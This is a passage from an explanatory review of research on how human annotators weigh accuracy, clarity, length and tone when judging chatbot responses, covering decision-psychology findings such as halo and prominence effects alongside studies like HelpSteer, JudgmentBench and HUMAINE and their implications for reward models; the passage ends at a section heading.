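A label for A could come from an annotator who weighed the error and forgave it, or from one who stopped at the diagnosis.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) compared several such rules. US adults each made 100 choices, either between homes to rent or between films, using a table that listed nine attributes of each option. The researchers worked out which rule best fitted each person's choices. Full weighted adding was the best fit for only 40% of people. About half of those choosing homes relied on a single attribute, compared with 15% of those choosing films. Other shortcuts included giving every attribute the same weight,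 and noting which option was better on an attribute but not by how much.

The difference between homes and films suggests that the rule people use depends on what they are judging, so we shouldn't assume that either percentage applies to chatbot answers. Morris and colleagues also acknowledge that a long series of low-stakes choices may have led people to take shortcuts. Annotation work is often similarly repetitive.

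### How comparing changes the weights

#### The most prominent attribute

When people have to choose between two options, they give extra weight to the attribute they consider most important. In 1975, Paul Slovic asked people to adjust one of two options until both seemed equally good, and later asked them to choose between the two. People tended to choose the option that was better on the more important attribute, although their choices should have split about evenly if the options were equal.

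Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, proposed that this happens because the weight people give each attribute depends on the task. Making two options equal requires people to think about how much of one attribute is worth how much of another. People choosing between options can skip that step and easily decide by picking the one that is better on the attribute that matters most.

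Suppose an annotator would say, on reflection, that the wrong temperature exactly cancels out A's better diagnosis and clarity. That corresponds to weights of 2 for accuracy and 1 each for diagnosis and clarity. If the act of choosing raises the weight of accuracy to 2.5, the log-odds fall from 0 to −0.5 and A wins only 38% of the time. A statistical fit to many such choices would give a weight of 2.5, and a developer might mistake it for the trade-off the annotator would endorse.

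Asking people how strongly they prefer an option may not prevent the more important attribute from having extra influence. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* reports that this extra influence appeared in judgements of preference strength as well as in plain choices. The attribute's influence on ratings was between its influence on choices and on matching.

The effect is better established than its explanation. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) ran three experiments in which people either rated the attractiveness of gambles or named a buying price. The order of preference changed with the question. The data fit a theory in which the question changes the process people use to judge the gambles, rather than the theory of task-dependent weights.

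#### Judging alone and side by side

Some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison. *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) studied this with two dictionaries, one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover, the other with 10,000 entries and no damage. People who saw only one dictionary put a higher average price on the intact one, but people who saw both valued the larger one more. Most people have no idea how many entries a good dictionary has, as Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) points out, but they can judge a torn cover without a comparison.

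Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein reviewed many studies with reversals of this kind and gave the same explanation, that an attribute has little effect on people's judgments when they can't tell whether its value is good or bad.

In the bread pair, the missing diagnosis is like the number of entries. Someone reading B alone may not notice that it leaves out dead yeast, but reading A as well makes the omission obvious. Rambling is easy to notice with or without a comparison, while the wrong temperature is hard to notice unless B gives a different one. Reading the responses side by side therefore probably helps A.

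Conversable Economist's *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018) reports that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects the inference that comparisons give truer judgments because they provide more information. Chatbot users normally see one answer, so a comparison can draw attention to a difference in style that no user would have noticed. But things users don't notice can also harm them. A baker who reads only B still needs the diagnosis it leaves out, so in this case the comparison gives the better judgment.

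### Choices that run in circles

The cycles in Xing's analysis came from the pooled votes of many people, but one person might also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) tried to produce such cycles. Students chose between five gambles, two at a time. Across the five, the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 while the chance of winning rose from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24. Each gamble's card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance as part of a disc, which made small differences in chance hard to judge.

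One student took the higher prize in 75–85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, but chose the first gamble over the last only 15% of the time. Six of the eight students showed cycles, and five of them departed from a consistent ordering to a statistically significant degree. Tversky had picked these eight from 18 because their choices in a preliminary session already tended toward cycles, so the result shows that cycles can occur but doesn't measure how common they are.

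A second experiment used college applicants described by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Among 15 students, again preselected, 31% of the sets of three applicants produced a cycle, compared with the 20% expected if each student had a consistent order but chose with some noise. None of the students realised that their preferences were circular.

This pattern arises when people choose on the most important attribute unless the difference is small, in which case they choose on another attribute. Suppose three answers to the bread question have no errors, one minor error and two minor errors, and each is clearer than the one before. An annotator who overlooks a difference of one minor error will choose on clarity, preferring the second answer to the first and the third to the second. But the same annotator won't overlook a difference of two errors, and so will prefer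 the first answer to the third.

Cycles can arise even when people use all the information. Tversky considered people who compare two options one attribute at a time, turn each difference into an advantage for one option, and add up the advantages. He proved that with three or more attributes, their choices are guaranteed to be free of cycles only if each advantage is proportional to the difference. For example, if a difference twice as large counts for more than twice as much, some set of options will produce a cycle.

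Tversky expected people to compare options on each attribute in turn when they see them attribute by attribute, and to add up each option's value separately when they see one option at a time. An annotator who works through a list of criteria for both responses is closer to the first case, while one who reads two long responses in turn is closer to the second.

The evidence for cycles remains disputed. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, re-examined Tversky's data and later studies and argued that there was no clear evidence of cycles. People whose preferences change from moment to moment, but are consistent at any one moment, could have made the same choices. Birnbaum (2010) found that few people's choices between gambles fitted the kind of rule Tversky had proposed. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) were still comparing explanations in *Violations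 of transitive preference*.

### Halo effects and the reasons people give

In all these rules, a person's view of each attribute is an input to the overall verdict. But an overall impression also tends to affect how people judge separate attributes, which is called the halo effect.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, showed 118 students one of two filmed interviews with the same Belgian lecturer. In one he was warm and enthusiastic, and in the other cold and distrustful of students. On an eight-point scale, students' liking for him averaged 5.48 after the warm interview and 3.18 after the cold one. Most students who saw the warm interview found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold one found them irritating. About half of those who saw the warm interview found his accent irritating, compared with nearly all of those who saw the cold one.

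The instructor might have smiled more in the warm interview. To check, Nisbett and Wilson showed the films without sound to 34 other students, whose ratings of his appearance and mannerisms hardly differed between versions. This controls well for what students could see, but it can't rule out a change in his accent, so the result for accent is less certain.

The students also misjudged what had influenced them. Most of those asked denied that liking or disliking the lecturer had affected their ratings of his attributes. Those who saw the cold version tended to say instead that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less.

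*When You're Hot, You're Hot!* describes a related experiment in which students who were led to expect a warm lecturer rated him more effective and more humorous. Nisbett and Wilson also describe an earlier study by Landy and Sigall, in which male students gave an essay higher marks when they thought an attractive woman had written it, especially if the essay was poor.

For the bread pair, a halo could make an annotator who enjoys A's clear explanation rate its accuracy too highly. The accuracy rating would then partly result from the verdict, so it would not be an independent reason for choosing A. Researchers have since looked for this pattern among annotators of model outputs.

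Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often can't observe why they made a judgement and instead give a plausible explanation. In one study, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked.

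In another study, Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without two descriptive passages. Removing the passages changed the average rating of emotional impact by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of those who had read one of the passages said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read the passages predicted much the same effect, which suggests that both groups relied on a general idea of what moves readers. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so these studies can't show how often people are wrong in general.

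Later evidence is mixed. *People confabulate with high confidence* describes experiments on "choice blindness", in which researchers show participants the face they rejected as if they had chosen it. Some participants then explain why that face is more attractive.

Morris and colleagues, by contrast, found that people knew a good deal about their own weights. The weights people reported correlated with those fitted to their choices at an average of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. Other people who saw the same choices, and were paid for accuracy, guessed the weights less accurately. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted a correlation of only 0.44 for homes. Participants were less accurate about their whole method of choosing, which 35–47% identified correctly, compared with the 17% expected by chance.

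Farber (2026), a student thesis on food choices, reports much less self-knowledge. Only 12.9% of 471 participants correctly identified which of nine attributes mattered most in their choices, and random guessing would give about 11%. But each person made just 27 choices, and simulations by Morris and colleagues indicated that about 100 were needed to measure individual weights accurately. Some of the apparent errors may therefore come from Farber's estimates of what mattered, rather than from the participants' answers.

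Morris and colleagues gave people a table that named every attribute. The researchers think it plausible that people are less aware of less explicit influences. Annotators who explain a choice between two long answers usually have to identify what influenced them without such a table.

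## Controlled studies of annotators judging model outputs

Researchers can study what influenced an overall verdict without asking the annotator, by having other people list the errors in the same responses. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) did this in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* for 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them and people wrote the rest. One group of crowdworkers marked which of ten types of error each output contained, such as factual errors, repetition or refusal of a reasonable request. A different group scored the same outputs for overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

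### How much each error lowers the score

Hosking and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts an output's overall score from the errors marked in it. An error type's weight is the number of points the predicted score falls when that error is present. Six of the ten types had a weight above zero. Refusal had the largest weight, and factual errors and inconsistency (misrepresenting information in the prompt) had much smaller ones. The other four types, including harmful content and poor grammar, were too rare to tell how much people mind them.

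The small weight for factual errors may understate how much people care about truth. Factual errors were the hardest type to mark. Agreement between annotators was 0.94 for refusal but only 0.64 for factuality, where 1 is perfect agreement, and random mistakes in marking shrink a regression weight towards zero. The marks also don't record how serious an error is, so advice that kills the yeast and a wrong date for the invention of baking powder would each count as one factual error, whereas a refusal always leaves the user without an answer.

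### Responses to the wrong prompt

As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included responses that the same model had written to a different prompt. Annotators scored these below the other response in the pair more than 97% of the time. The low scores were right, since an answer about bicycle repair doesn't help someone who asked about baking bread. But answering the wrong prompt doesn't make a response less true, and the instructions told annotators to judge factuality regardless of what the request said.

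Annotators nevertheless marked the misplaced responses as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often. Their marks for repetition, refusal and formatting did not get worse. Hosking and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which people form an early impression of a response and then expect to find errors in a bad one. Some annotators may instead have misread the question and treated a true statement about bicycles as a wrong answer about bread. That would explain the factuality marks, but it would less easily explain the marks for self-contradiction.

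A halo effect would bias the regression in the opposite direction from careless marking. If both groups disliked a response, and the first group marked it as inaccurate for that reason, factual errors would seem to lower scores more than they do.

### Confident answers

A second experiment tested whether tone affects how many errors people find. Hosking and colleagues generated 1,500 outputs, some with a hidden instruction to sound cautious, assertive, simple or complex. Separate groups of annotators scored overall quality, marked errors, and rated how assertive and complex each output was. The researchers also checked 300 examples themselves for each error type to estimate the true error rates. The table shows how many responses the annotators and the researchers each marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

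| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative and assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the most errors in the cautious responses and the fewest in the assertive ones, and the researchers found the reverse. The 300 checks were spread over five conditions, so each figure in the last column comes from about 60 responses, and the differences within that column could be chance. The gap between the two columns is too large to be explained by chance. The researchers acknowledge that their own marks aren't strictly unbiased, but those marks would have to be very wrong to account for the gap.

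The crowdworkers were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. They earned 60p per pair, and their median pay of over £13 an hour implies that a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two responses for every type of error. The researchers may have combined the marks by majority, as in the first experiment. An error that only one of four workers caught would then not have counted, so individual workers may have caught more errors than the table suggests.

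More assertive outputs also received higher quality scores (the correlation was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity). A correlation can't show whether confidence makes an answer seem better or good answers tend to sound confident. The hidden instructions are a better test because they change the tone of answers to the same kinds of prompts. The assertive instruction raised quality scores slightly, and the cautious one produced the lowest scores. But the cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so refusals may explain part of that drop.

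In the bread pair, a confident tone could make Response A seem better overall and make the wrong temperature harder to notice.

### Later studies

The models in these experiments date from 2023, and the closest later studies repeat only parts of the design. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators treated an answer's density and number of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. They also missed factual errors in dense answers. This agrees with the earlier result, but the researchers observed how evaluators worked and did not experimentally vary density.

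*REPA* (Pugachev, Fenogenova and colleagues, 2025) based its error types partly on those of Hosking and colleagues. Three native speakers compared about 1,000 pairs of Russian responses on ten types of error and then overall. Under two of three ranking methods, the model that ranked first overall also ranked first on following the request and on factuality, while other models led on fluency. This is weak evidence that factual accuracy counted for more than fluency, because there were only six models, all fairly small and old. The same people also made the overall and separate judgements, so a halo effect could produce the same pattern.

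Human error marks can be unreliable. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reviewed 108 annotations by crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying task and judged only 45.3% of the annotations correct. The workers were marking problems in particular passages, which is harder than answering yes or no about a whole response, but any regression on human error marks still relies on a noisy record of the errors.

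### Missing an error and discounting it

The earlier calculation with the 60 °C advice showed that an error few annotators notice can look like one they don't mind. If annotators miss the error, developers need better-informed annotators, but if they notice it and discount it, developers need to change the instructions or accept that users don't much mind the error.

The table above is evidence that workers missed errors, since they only had to say whether an error was present. Hosking and colleagues also had these workers give an overall score after marking errors. For nearly every error type, these scores correlated more strongly with the errors than the other group's scores did. Perhaps people penalise errors once they have looked for them. But workers may also have given errors more weight because the list suggested that errors should matter. The correlation could also be stronger because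 a worker's error marks and overall score both reflect the same general impression.

Pairs that differ little except in accuracy give a cleaner test of whether annotators notice errors. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built 100 such pairs. A language model wrote two similar answers to a factual question, and the researchers put one to three wrong names, numbers or dates into one of them. Three human annotators declared a tie 18% of the time and picked the accurate answer in 76.8% of their other judgements.

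That amounts to 63% right, 19% wrong and 18% tied. If annotators who missed the errors but still picked a winner were guessing, about 19% of the judgements were right by luck, and only about 44% came from people who had noticed the errors. The answers were only five or eight sentences long, and an annotator with a mixed pair has more to think about.

None of these studies isolates how much weight annotators give an error. Researchers could do that by telling half of the annotators about the wrong temperature in Response A and comparing the two groups' verdicts. If nearly everyone who was told still chose A, the error's weight would be small.

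### Fact-checking tools

#### For AI judges

Findeis and colleagues built their pairs to test whether tools help AI judges. Their fact-checker splits a response into claims, rewrites each to make sense alone, and searches the web for support. The judge receives the results before deciding.

With a simple prompt, GPT-4o picked the accurate answer 63% of the time without the tool and 81% with it. With a longer prompt instructing GPT-4o to write its own answer first, accuracy was 78% without the tool and 80% with it, so better instructions alone produced most of the gain. Giving GPT-4o web search and a code interpreter without the step-by-step procedure made no notable difference. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the gains for current judges may be quite different.

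Tools helped more with hard programming problems, where running the code raised one judge's accuracy from 38% to 72%. They helped some judges on hard mathematics, but accuracy stayed around 56%.

A tool can also change how much weight a judge gives an attribute. Some of the 30 mistakes the researchers inspected involved harmful requests, where the right choice was the response that refused. In these cases, the judge fact-checked both responses and chose the more accurate one, giving accuracy too much weight.

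#### For people

Findeis and colleagues gave the fact-checker only to AI judges, so these results don't show that tools help human annotators. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers could use a search engine and still marked far fewer errors than the researchers did. A search helps only if someone suspects a claim enough to look it up, and 60 °C doesn't look suspicious to most people. A tool that checks every claim would avoid that problem, but annotators might rely on it too much. Hosking and colleagues cite work by Si and others, who found that people can rely too much on a language model's explanation when it is convincing but wrong.

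### Lawyers comparing whole documents

Scoring a response against a detailed list may not work better than judging it as a whole, even if people miss errors when they judge the whole. The best evidence for this comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience judged AI-written work on 30 realistic legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. For each task, a language model wrote outputs at three intended levels of quality: excellent, good and intermediate.

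Lawyers either compared the outputs in pairs or scored each one on a rubric that legal experts had written for the task. Each lawyer switched methods with each new task.

| | Comparing two outputs | Scoring one output on a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements collected | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Correlation with the intended order, after pooling judgements | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Share of pairs in which the intended better output won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
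| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The two measures of success differ so much because pooling cancels out individual mistakes. Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of quality levels. If each comparison is independently right 67% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time. So a single comparison by an experienced lawyer was only a moderately good guide to the intended order, and most preference datasets have only a few labels per pair.

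Pooling didn't make the rubrics work well, because they rarely gave the outputs different scores. When Yang and colleagues compared outputs from different levels on a single criterion, both received the same number of points about three-quarters of the time. When they compared excellent outputs with intermediate ones, the better output received more points in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%. In a sample of five rubrics, most items corresponded to one of the qualities that the researchers had varied, but mostly to completeness. Such a rubric gives little credit for better reasoning about the same content. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that different rubrics might have done better.

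#### Was the better output better throughout?

Each prompt used to produce the outputs set a single level for all six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. The better output was therefore meant to be a dominant response, and a lawyer who chose it had no trade-off to make. Yang and colleagues say that real legal work is more likely to be mixed, for example a brief with deep analysis but imprecise wording. The main result is weak evidence of how well people judge mixed pairs.

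The outputs may not have followed this design exactly. When the language model GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics, the excellent outputs earned more points than the intermediate ones (10.3 against 9.4 on average) but also lost more to penalties for faults such as invented or irrelevant material (3.0 against 1.9). However, penalties made little difference to the lawyers' rubric rankings.

Yang and colleagues tested mixed profiles, but only with GPT-5.4 as the judge. They varied the six qualities separately and compared outputs whose average level differed by one step. Comparisons favoured the output with the higher average in 58% of cases and rubrics did so in 45%, a gap similar to the one for uniform profiles. If the researchers matched the profiles at random, about 59% of the pairs involved no trade-off, because the output with the higher average was at least as good on all six qualities.

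#### The effect of length

The better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original comparisons. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues generated new versions of the weaker outputs that were longer than the excellent ones. Twelve of the lawyers returned to judge 300 of these pairs. They chose the excellent output 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% before.

If being longer helps an output as much as being shorter hurts it, and nothing else changed, then length accounts for 13.3 of the original 20.3 percentage points above chance, and everything else accounts for 7.0. This split is imprecise, and the share due to everything else could be anywhere from 6% to 57%. Length can also be a real advantage, because a longer legal analysis may cover more of what the client needs.

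These altered pairs are the closest the study comes to showing people a mixed pair, since one output was intended to be better while the other was longer and perhaps covered more. The lawyers were slightly more likely to choose the longer output. As with the bread pair, we can't tell from their choices whether they valued the extra material or took length as a sign of quality.

### Scoring against comparing

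Yang and colleagues' methods differ in two ways. In one, annotators compare whole outputs, and in the other, they score outputs on separate criteria. The lawyers may have done better with the first method because they judged the whole output or because they saw two outputs side by side.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared two ways of collecting overall judgements of responses. Annotators scored single responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, chose the better of two responses or called them equal. For 500 pairs that people judged both ways, the scores and the comparisons gave the same result only 40.6% of the time.

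Most mismatches involved ties. In 45% of pairs, one method gave a tie and the other a winner. The methods gave opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs, or about a third of the pairs where both gave a winner.

Some mismatches would occur even if the method made no difference, because annotators also disagree with one another. Bansal and colleagues checked one annotator's comparisons against the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting a tie against a winner as half an agreement. Calculated the same way, agreement between the two methods is 63.1%. The low headline figure is therefore weak evidence that scoring and comparing bring out different preferences.

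The paper is also unclear about which attributes gain weight. Its abstract states that annotators rewarded dense responses when scoring and accuracy when comparing, but in the example it discusses, the people comparing responses favoured the denser one and the people scoring them marked it down.

Whether human evaluators compared responses or scored them affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on an AI judge's scores and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When human evaluators compared responses, the reward model trained on comparisons improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on scores by 5.3. When they scored responses, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points, respectively.

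*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) separates comparing from holistic judgement more cleanly, in a study of paintings. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three categories. The same experts scored the paintings from 1 to 5 and compared them in pairs, on overall quality and on four separate qualities such as composition and brush technique. On a scale where 1 means that all experts rank the paintings identically, agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality, and it remained higher when the researchers equalised the number of judgements.

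Comparisons also improved agreement on separate qualities, so the lawyers' success may have come partly from comparing rather than from judging the whole. If so, annotators could compare responses one quality at a time, as Pugachev and colleagues' annotators did. But experts can agree and still be wrong, and a legal memo takes much longer to absorb than a painting.

Zhao and colleagues used two statistical methods to turn the comparisons into values on the five-point scale, but they still needed scores to fix the scale. For this they used paintings whose scores the experts agreed on. Without those paintings, the average gap between the two methods' results grew from 0.16 to 0.28 points.

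## Ratings of separate qualities, overall verdicts and disagreement

Hosking and colleagues had one group of people mark errors and another give overall scores. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, the same person rated both the separate qualities of a response and its overall helpfulness, so these datasets show how one annotator's ratings relate to each other.

For the original *HelpSteer* dataset (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), about 200 US annotators rated 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and overall helpfulness. A weighted sum of the other four ratings explained 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness.

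Correctness alone explained 72.7% of the variance in helpfulness ratings (the square of their correlation, about 0.85), and the other three attributes added only 0.3 percentage points. Coherence correlated with helpfulness at 0.63, presumably because coherent responses also tended to be correct. A developer who looked only at that correlation would overestimate how much annotators cared about coherence.

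### Why correctness and helpfulness almost coincide

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise with about 1,000 annotators, stronger models, and prompts mostly from real ChatGPT conversations. The table compares how strongly each attribute correlated with helpfulness in the two datasets.

| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
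| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the rise for correctness to the quality of the newer models. Almost every response was coherent (3.64 out of 4 on average), so how helpful a response was depended on its correctness. They read the fall for verbosity as a sign that length influenced annotators less.

The team also changed how it collected ratings. In the first dataset, one annotator rated each response. In the second, three to five did, and the team kept the three who agreed best. It also excluded about half of all annotations. Averaging several people's ratings cancels random mistakes, which raises correlations. For example, in *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), a study of AI models that handle audio, ratings of separate qualities correlated with overall satisfaction at between 0.63 and 0.78 across 776 conversations.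 After averaging by model, the lowest correlation was 0.95. But the correlation for verbosity fell between the team's two datasets, when averaging should have raised it too, so better measurement can't be the whole explanation.

The correlation of 0.94 may mean that annotators worked out what was right and wrong in each response and based the overall rating on that. It may also reflect a halo effect, in which annotators formed a general impression and let it determine both ratings. The guidelines did show annotators how to rate correctness and helpfulness separately. In one example, a user asks whether a paragraph contains religious comments, yes or no. The answer "No" gets 4 for both, while a full sentence with the same content gets 4 for correctness and 3 for helpfulness. We don't know how often annotators made such distinctions themselves.

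Training results might help to choose between the readings, because labels that track real correctness should make a model more truthful. When Wang and colleagues trained a model with DPO on the helpfulness ratings, its score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, rose from 60.3% to 63.2%. But when they used reinforcement learning with a reward that explicitly counted correctness, the score fell to 56.3%. They suspect that this method made the model worse at answering multiple-choice questions, so the scores don't establish which reading is right.

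The definitions make a high correlation likely under either reading. The guidelines describe helpfulness as an "overall quality rating", and they include completeness in correctness, as NVIDIA's 2025 guideline does. The correctness rating therefore includes the main trade-off in the bread pair, so the 0.94 correlation doesn't show how annotators make that trade-off.

### The small weight on factual errors

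The 0.94 correlation between correctness and helpfulness in HelpSteer2 seems to conflict with the small weight that Hosking and colleagues found for factual errors. Different definitions explain part of the conflict. Hosking and colleagues counted refusal as a separate type of error, and it had the largest weight. In HelpSteer2, a response that doesn't attempt the task gets 0 for correctness, so refusals contribute to the correlation.

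The rest may come from whether the same person gave both ratings. Suppose again that 30% of annotators know that water at 60 °C kills yeast. If each annotator gives both ratings, those who know this rate Response A low on both correctness and overall helpfulness, and the others rate it high on both, so the two ratings are perfectly correlated. If different people give the two ratings, an annotator who marks the error is often paired with one who missed it, so the correctness rating predicts overall helpfulness poorly.

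The HelpSteer2 figures suggest that annotators' mistakes carried over between their helpfulness and correctness ratings. Two annotators agreed at about 0.79 on each quality, where 1 is perfect agreement, which gives an average of three ratings a reliability of roughly 0.92. The averages for the two qualities correlated at 0.94, and a correlation above roughly 0.92 would be unlikely if the mistakes were unrelated.

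This carry-over is compatible with both readings, since someone who misses an error will sincerely think the response is both correct and helpful. But it means the 0.94 measures the importance of errors that annotators noticed. The smaller weight is probably a better guide to how a reward model will treat errors in general, including those that annotators missed.

### Comparisons and written reasons

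*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) provides comparisons of the same responses. After rating both responses to a prompt, annotators chose the better one, said how much better it was, and wrote down why. The guidelines ranked following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and annotators were to favour the higher-ranked attribute in any trade-off.

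These guidelines also allowed annotators to choose "slightly better" only if the responses were equally correct and followed instructions equally well. Someone who thinks A only just beats B in the bread pair can't choose "slightly better", because the two differ in correctness. A strong grade in this dataset may therefore mean that the responses differed in an important attribute, even if the annotator found the choice close.

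The comparisons mostly agreed with the ratings. The strength of the preference correlated at 0.90 with the gap between the two helpfulness scores. But when the scores were equal, annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases, so a comparison can pick up differences that a five-point scale is too coarse to record.

#### What annotators wrote

Wang and colleagues had a language model check which qualities each written reason mentioned. About 90.1% mentioned qualities close to the rated attributes, such as relevance, structure or conciseness. Only 5.9% mentioned stylistic qualities such as friendliness or persuasiveness, and 1.4% mentioned sycophancy, which here means matching the user's style or agreeing with the user's beliefs. The team took this as evidence that its guidelines had kept annotators focused on substance.

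The analysis is better evidence of what annotators thought they should write about than of why they chose a response. The guidelines had told them which qualities to consider, and few people would write that they chose a response because it flattered someone. The analysis also used only one reason per pair, always from an annotator who agreed with the final verdict, so it left out the dissenters' reasons.

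Within the 90.1%, the reasons discussed how informative the responses were in 63.7% of cases and how truthful they were in only 16.0%. Perhaps most pairs didn't differ in truthfulness, or annotators noticed missing content more easily than false content. The check recorded only whether a reason discussed a quality, not which response it favoured. For the bread pair, "A finds the cause despite a wrong temperature" and "B is more accurate but finds no cause" would count the same way.

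#### Which format trained the better reward model

The team then trained reward models on each kind of data, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and tested them on RewardBench, where a reward model has to score the better of two responses higher.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five attributes | 92.4% |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0% |
| Preference labels without strength | 91.5% |
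| Preference labels, counted more if the preference was stronger | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then labels counted by strength | 93.7% |
| Written reasons followed by the verdict | 88.1% |

A further adjustment raised the best result to 94.1%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between ratings and comparisons matters little as long as training uses the strength of the preference. Combining the two helped slightly, which is consistent with each capturing something the other misses.

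Neither the separate attributes nor the written reasons improved accuracy. A model that used the same written format as the one in the last row, but was trained to output only the winner, reached 90.0%, so learning to write the reasons lowered accuracy. The researchers warn that they had only about 6,600 examples, written without much guidance. The attributes may have failed to help because correctness nearly duplicates helpfulness.

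Separate ratings also let a developer choose the weights after the annotators have finished. For their earlier 70-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues combined the predicted ratings with weights of 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence, 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity. These weights came from a search for the highest RewardBench score, so they are evidence of what scores well on that benchmark. The annotators may have weighed the attributes quite differently.

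### Overall verdicts on whole conversations

The largest recent collection of this kind is HUMAINE, a study by Prolific, which sells access to research participants and so has a commercial interest in showing that human judgements are valuable. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes the method. A paid participant in the UK or US picks a topic and sends the same messages to two anonymous models side by side. After at least three exchanges, the participant chooses a winner or a tie on task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and trust and safety, and then overall.

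People found it easier to give an overall verdict than to judge separate qualities. They declared a tie on trust and safety 65% of the time, but an overall tie only 10% of the time. This is compatible with people reaching an overall verdict by adding up the separate qualities, because a clear difference on one quality is enough to break an overall tie.

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* (2026) sorts 48,864 votes with an overall winner by how the four separate ratings related to it.

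| Pattern | Share of votes | Rating of the winner for likely future use (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| All dimensions favoured the winner, with at most one tie | about 42% | 4.52 |
| Some dimensions favoured the winner and the rest were ties | about 41% | 4.40 |
| At least one dimension favoured the loser | about 17% | 4.27 |

By the participants' own ratings, the winner was dominant in about 83% of these votes, and the other 17% involved a trade-off. People who made a trade-off were slightly less keen to use the winner again. Trade-offs against trust were most common in conversations about health, law, relationships and religion.

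The 17% figure probably understates how often single responses form mixed pairs. Participants rated whole conversations, with a median length of six exchanges, on four broad dimensions. A single task performance rating would cover both a good diagnosis and a wrong temperature, even if they came in different answers. Prolific also left out overall ties, which may include the most evenly balanced trade-offs.

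A halo effect could lower the figure further. In a factor analysis of the five ratings, including the overall one, a single factor explained 65% of the variance. Prolific interprets this factor as a general preference that influences all the other ratings. But 65% corresponds to an average correlation of roughly 0.6 between pairs of ratings, which could also arise if models that are better at the task also communicate better.

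Some participants may have ticked the same model on every line to finish sooner. People repeated their own rating pattern about 2.7 times as often as chance would predict, even across different topics and models. Prolific takes this as evidence that people have personal styles of judging, but a habit of rushing through forms would produce the same result.

#### The limit on predicting the winner

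Prolific also tried to predict the overall winner from the text of the conversations, using features such as length, hedging and quality scores from a language model. Accuracy reached at most about 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. Having a language model read both conversations and choose a winner changed accuracy by only about one percentage point, even when the model was also given the participant's explanations of earlier choices.

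In another attempt, the researchers showed a language model which side had won and asked it to explain why. They turned its explanations into features, such as whether an answer committed to a recommendation, and scored the conversations again on those features with the winner hidden. Prediction became 1.4 points worse, and Prolific concluded that the explanations had been after-the-fact rationalisations.

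Prolific suggests that the 66% limit on prediction accuracy and the general factor's 65% share of variance probably match for a reason, because a predictor can at best recover the general preference. This argument is weak because a share of variance starts at zero, while random guessing between two responses is already right 50% of the time, so there is no reason for the two numbers to be equal.

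#### Substance and flattery

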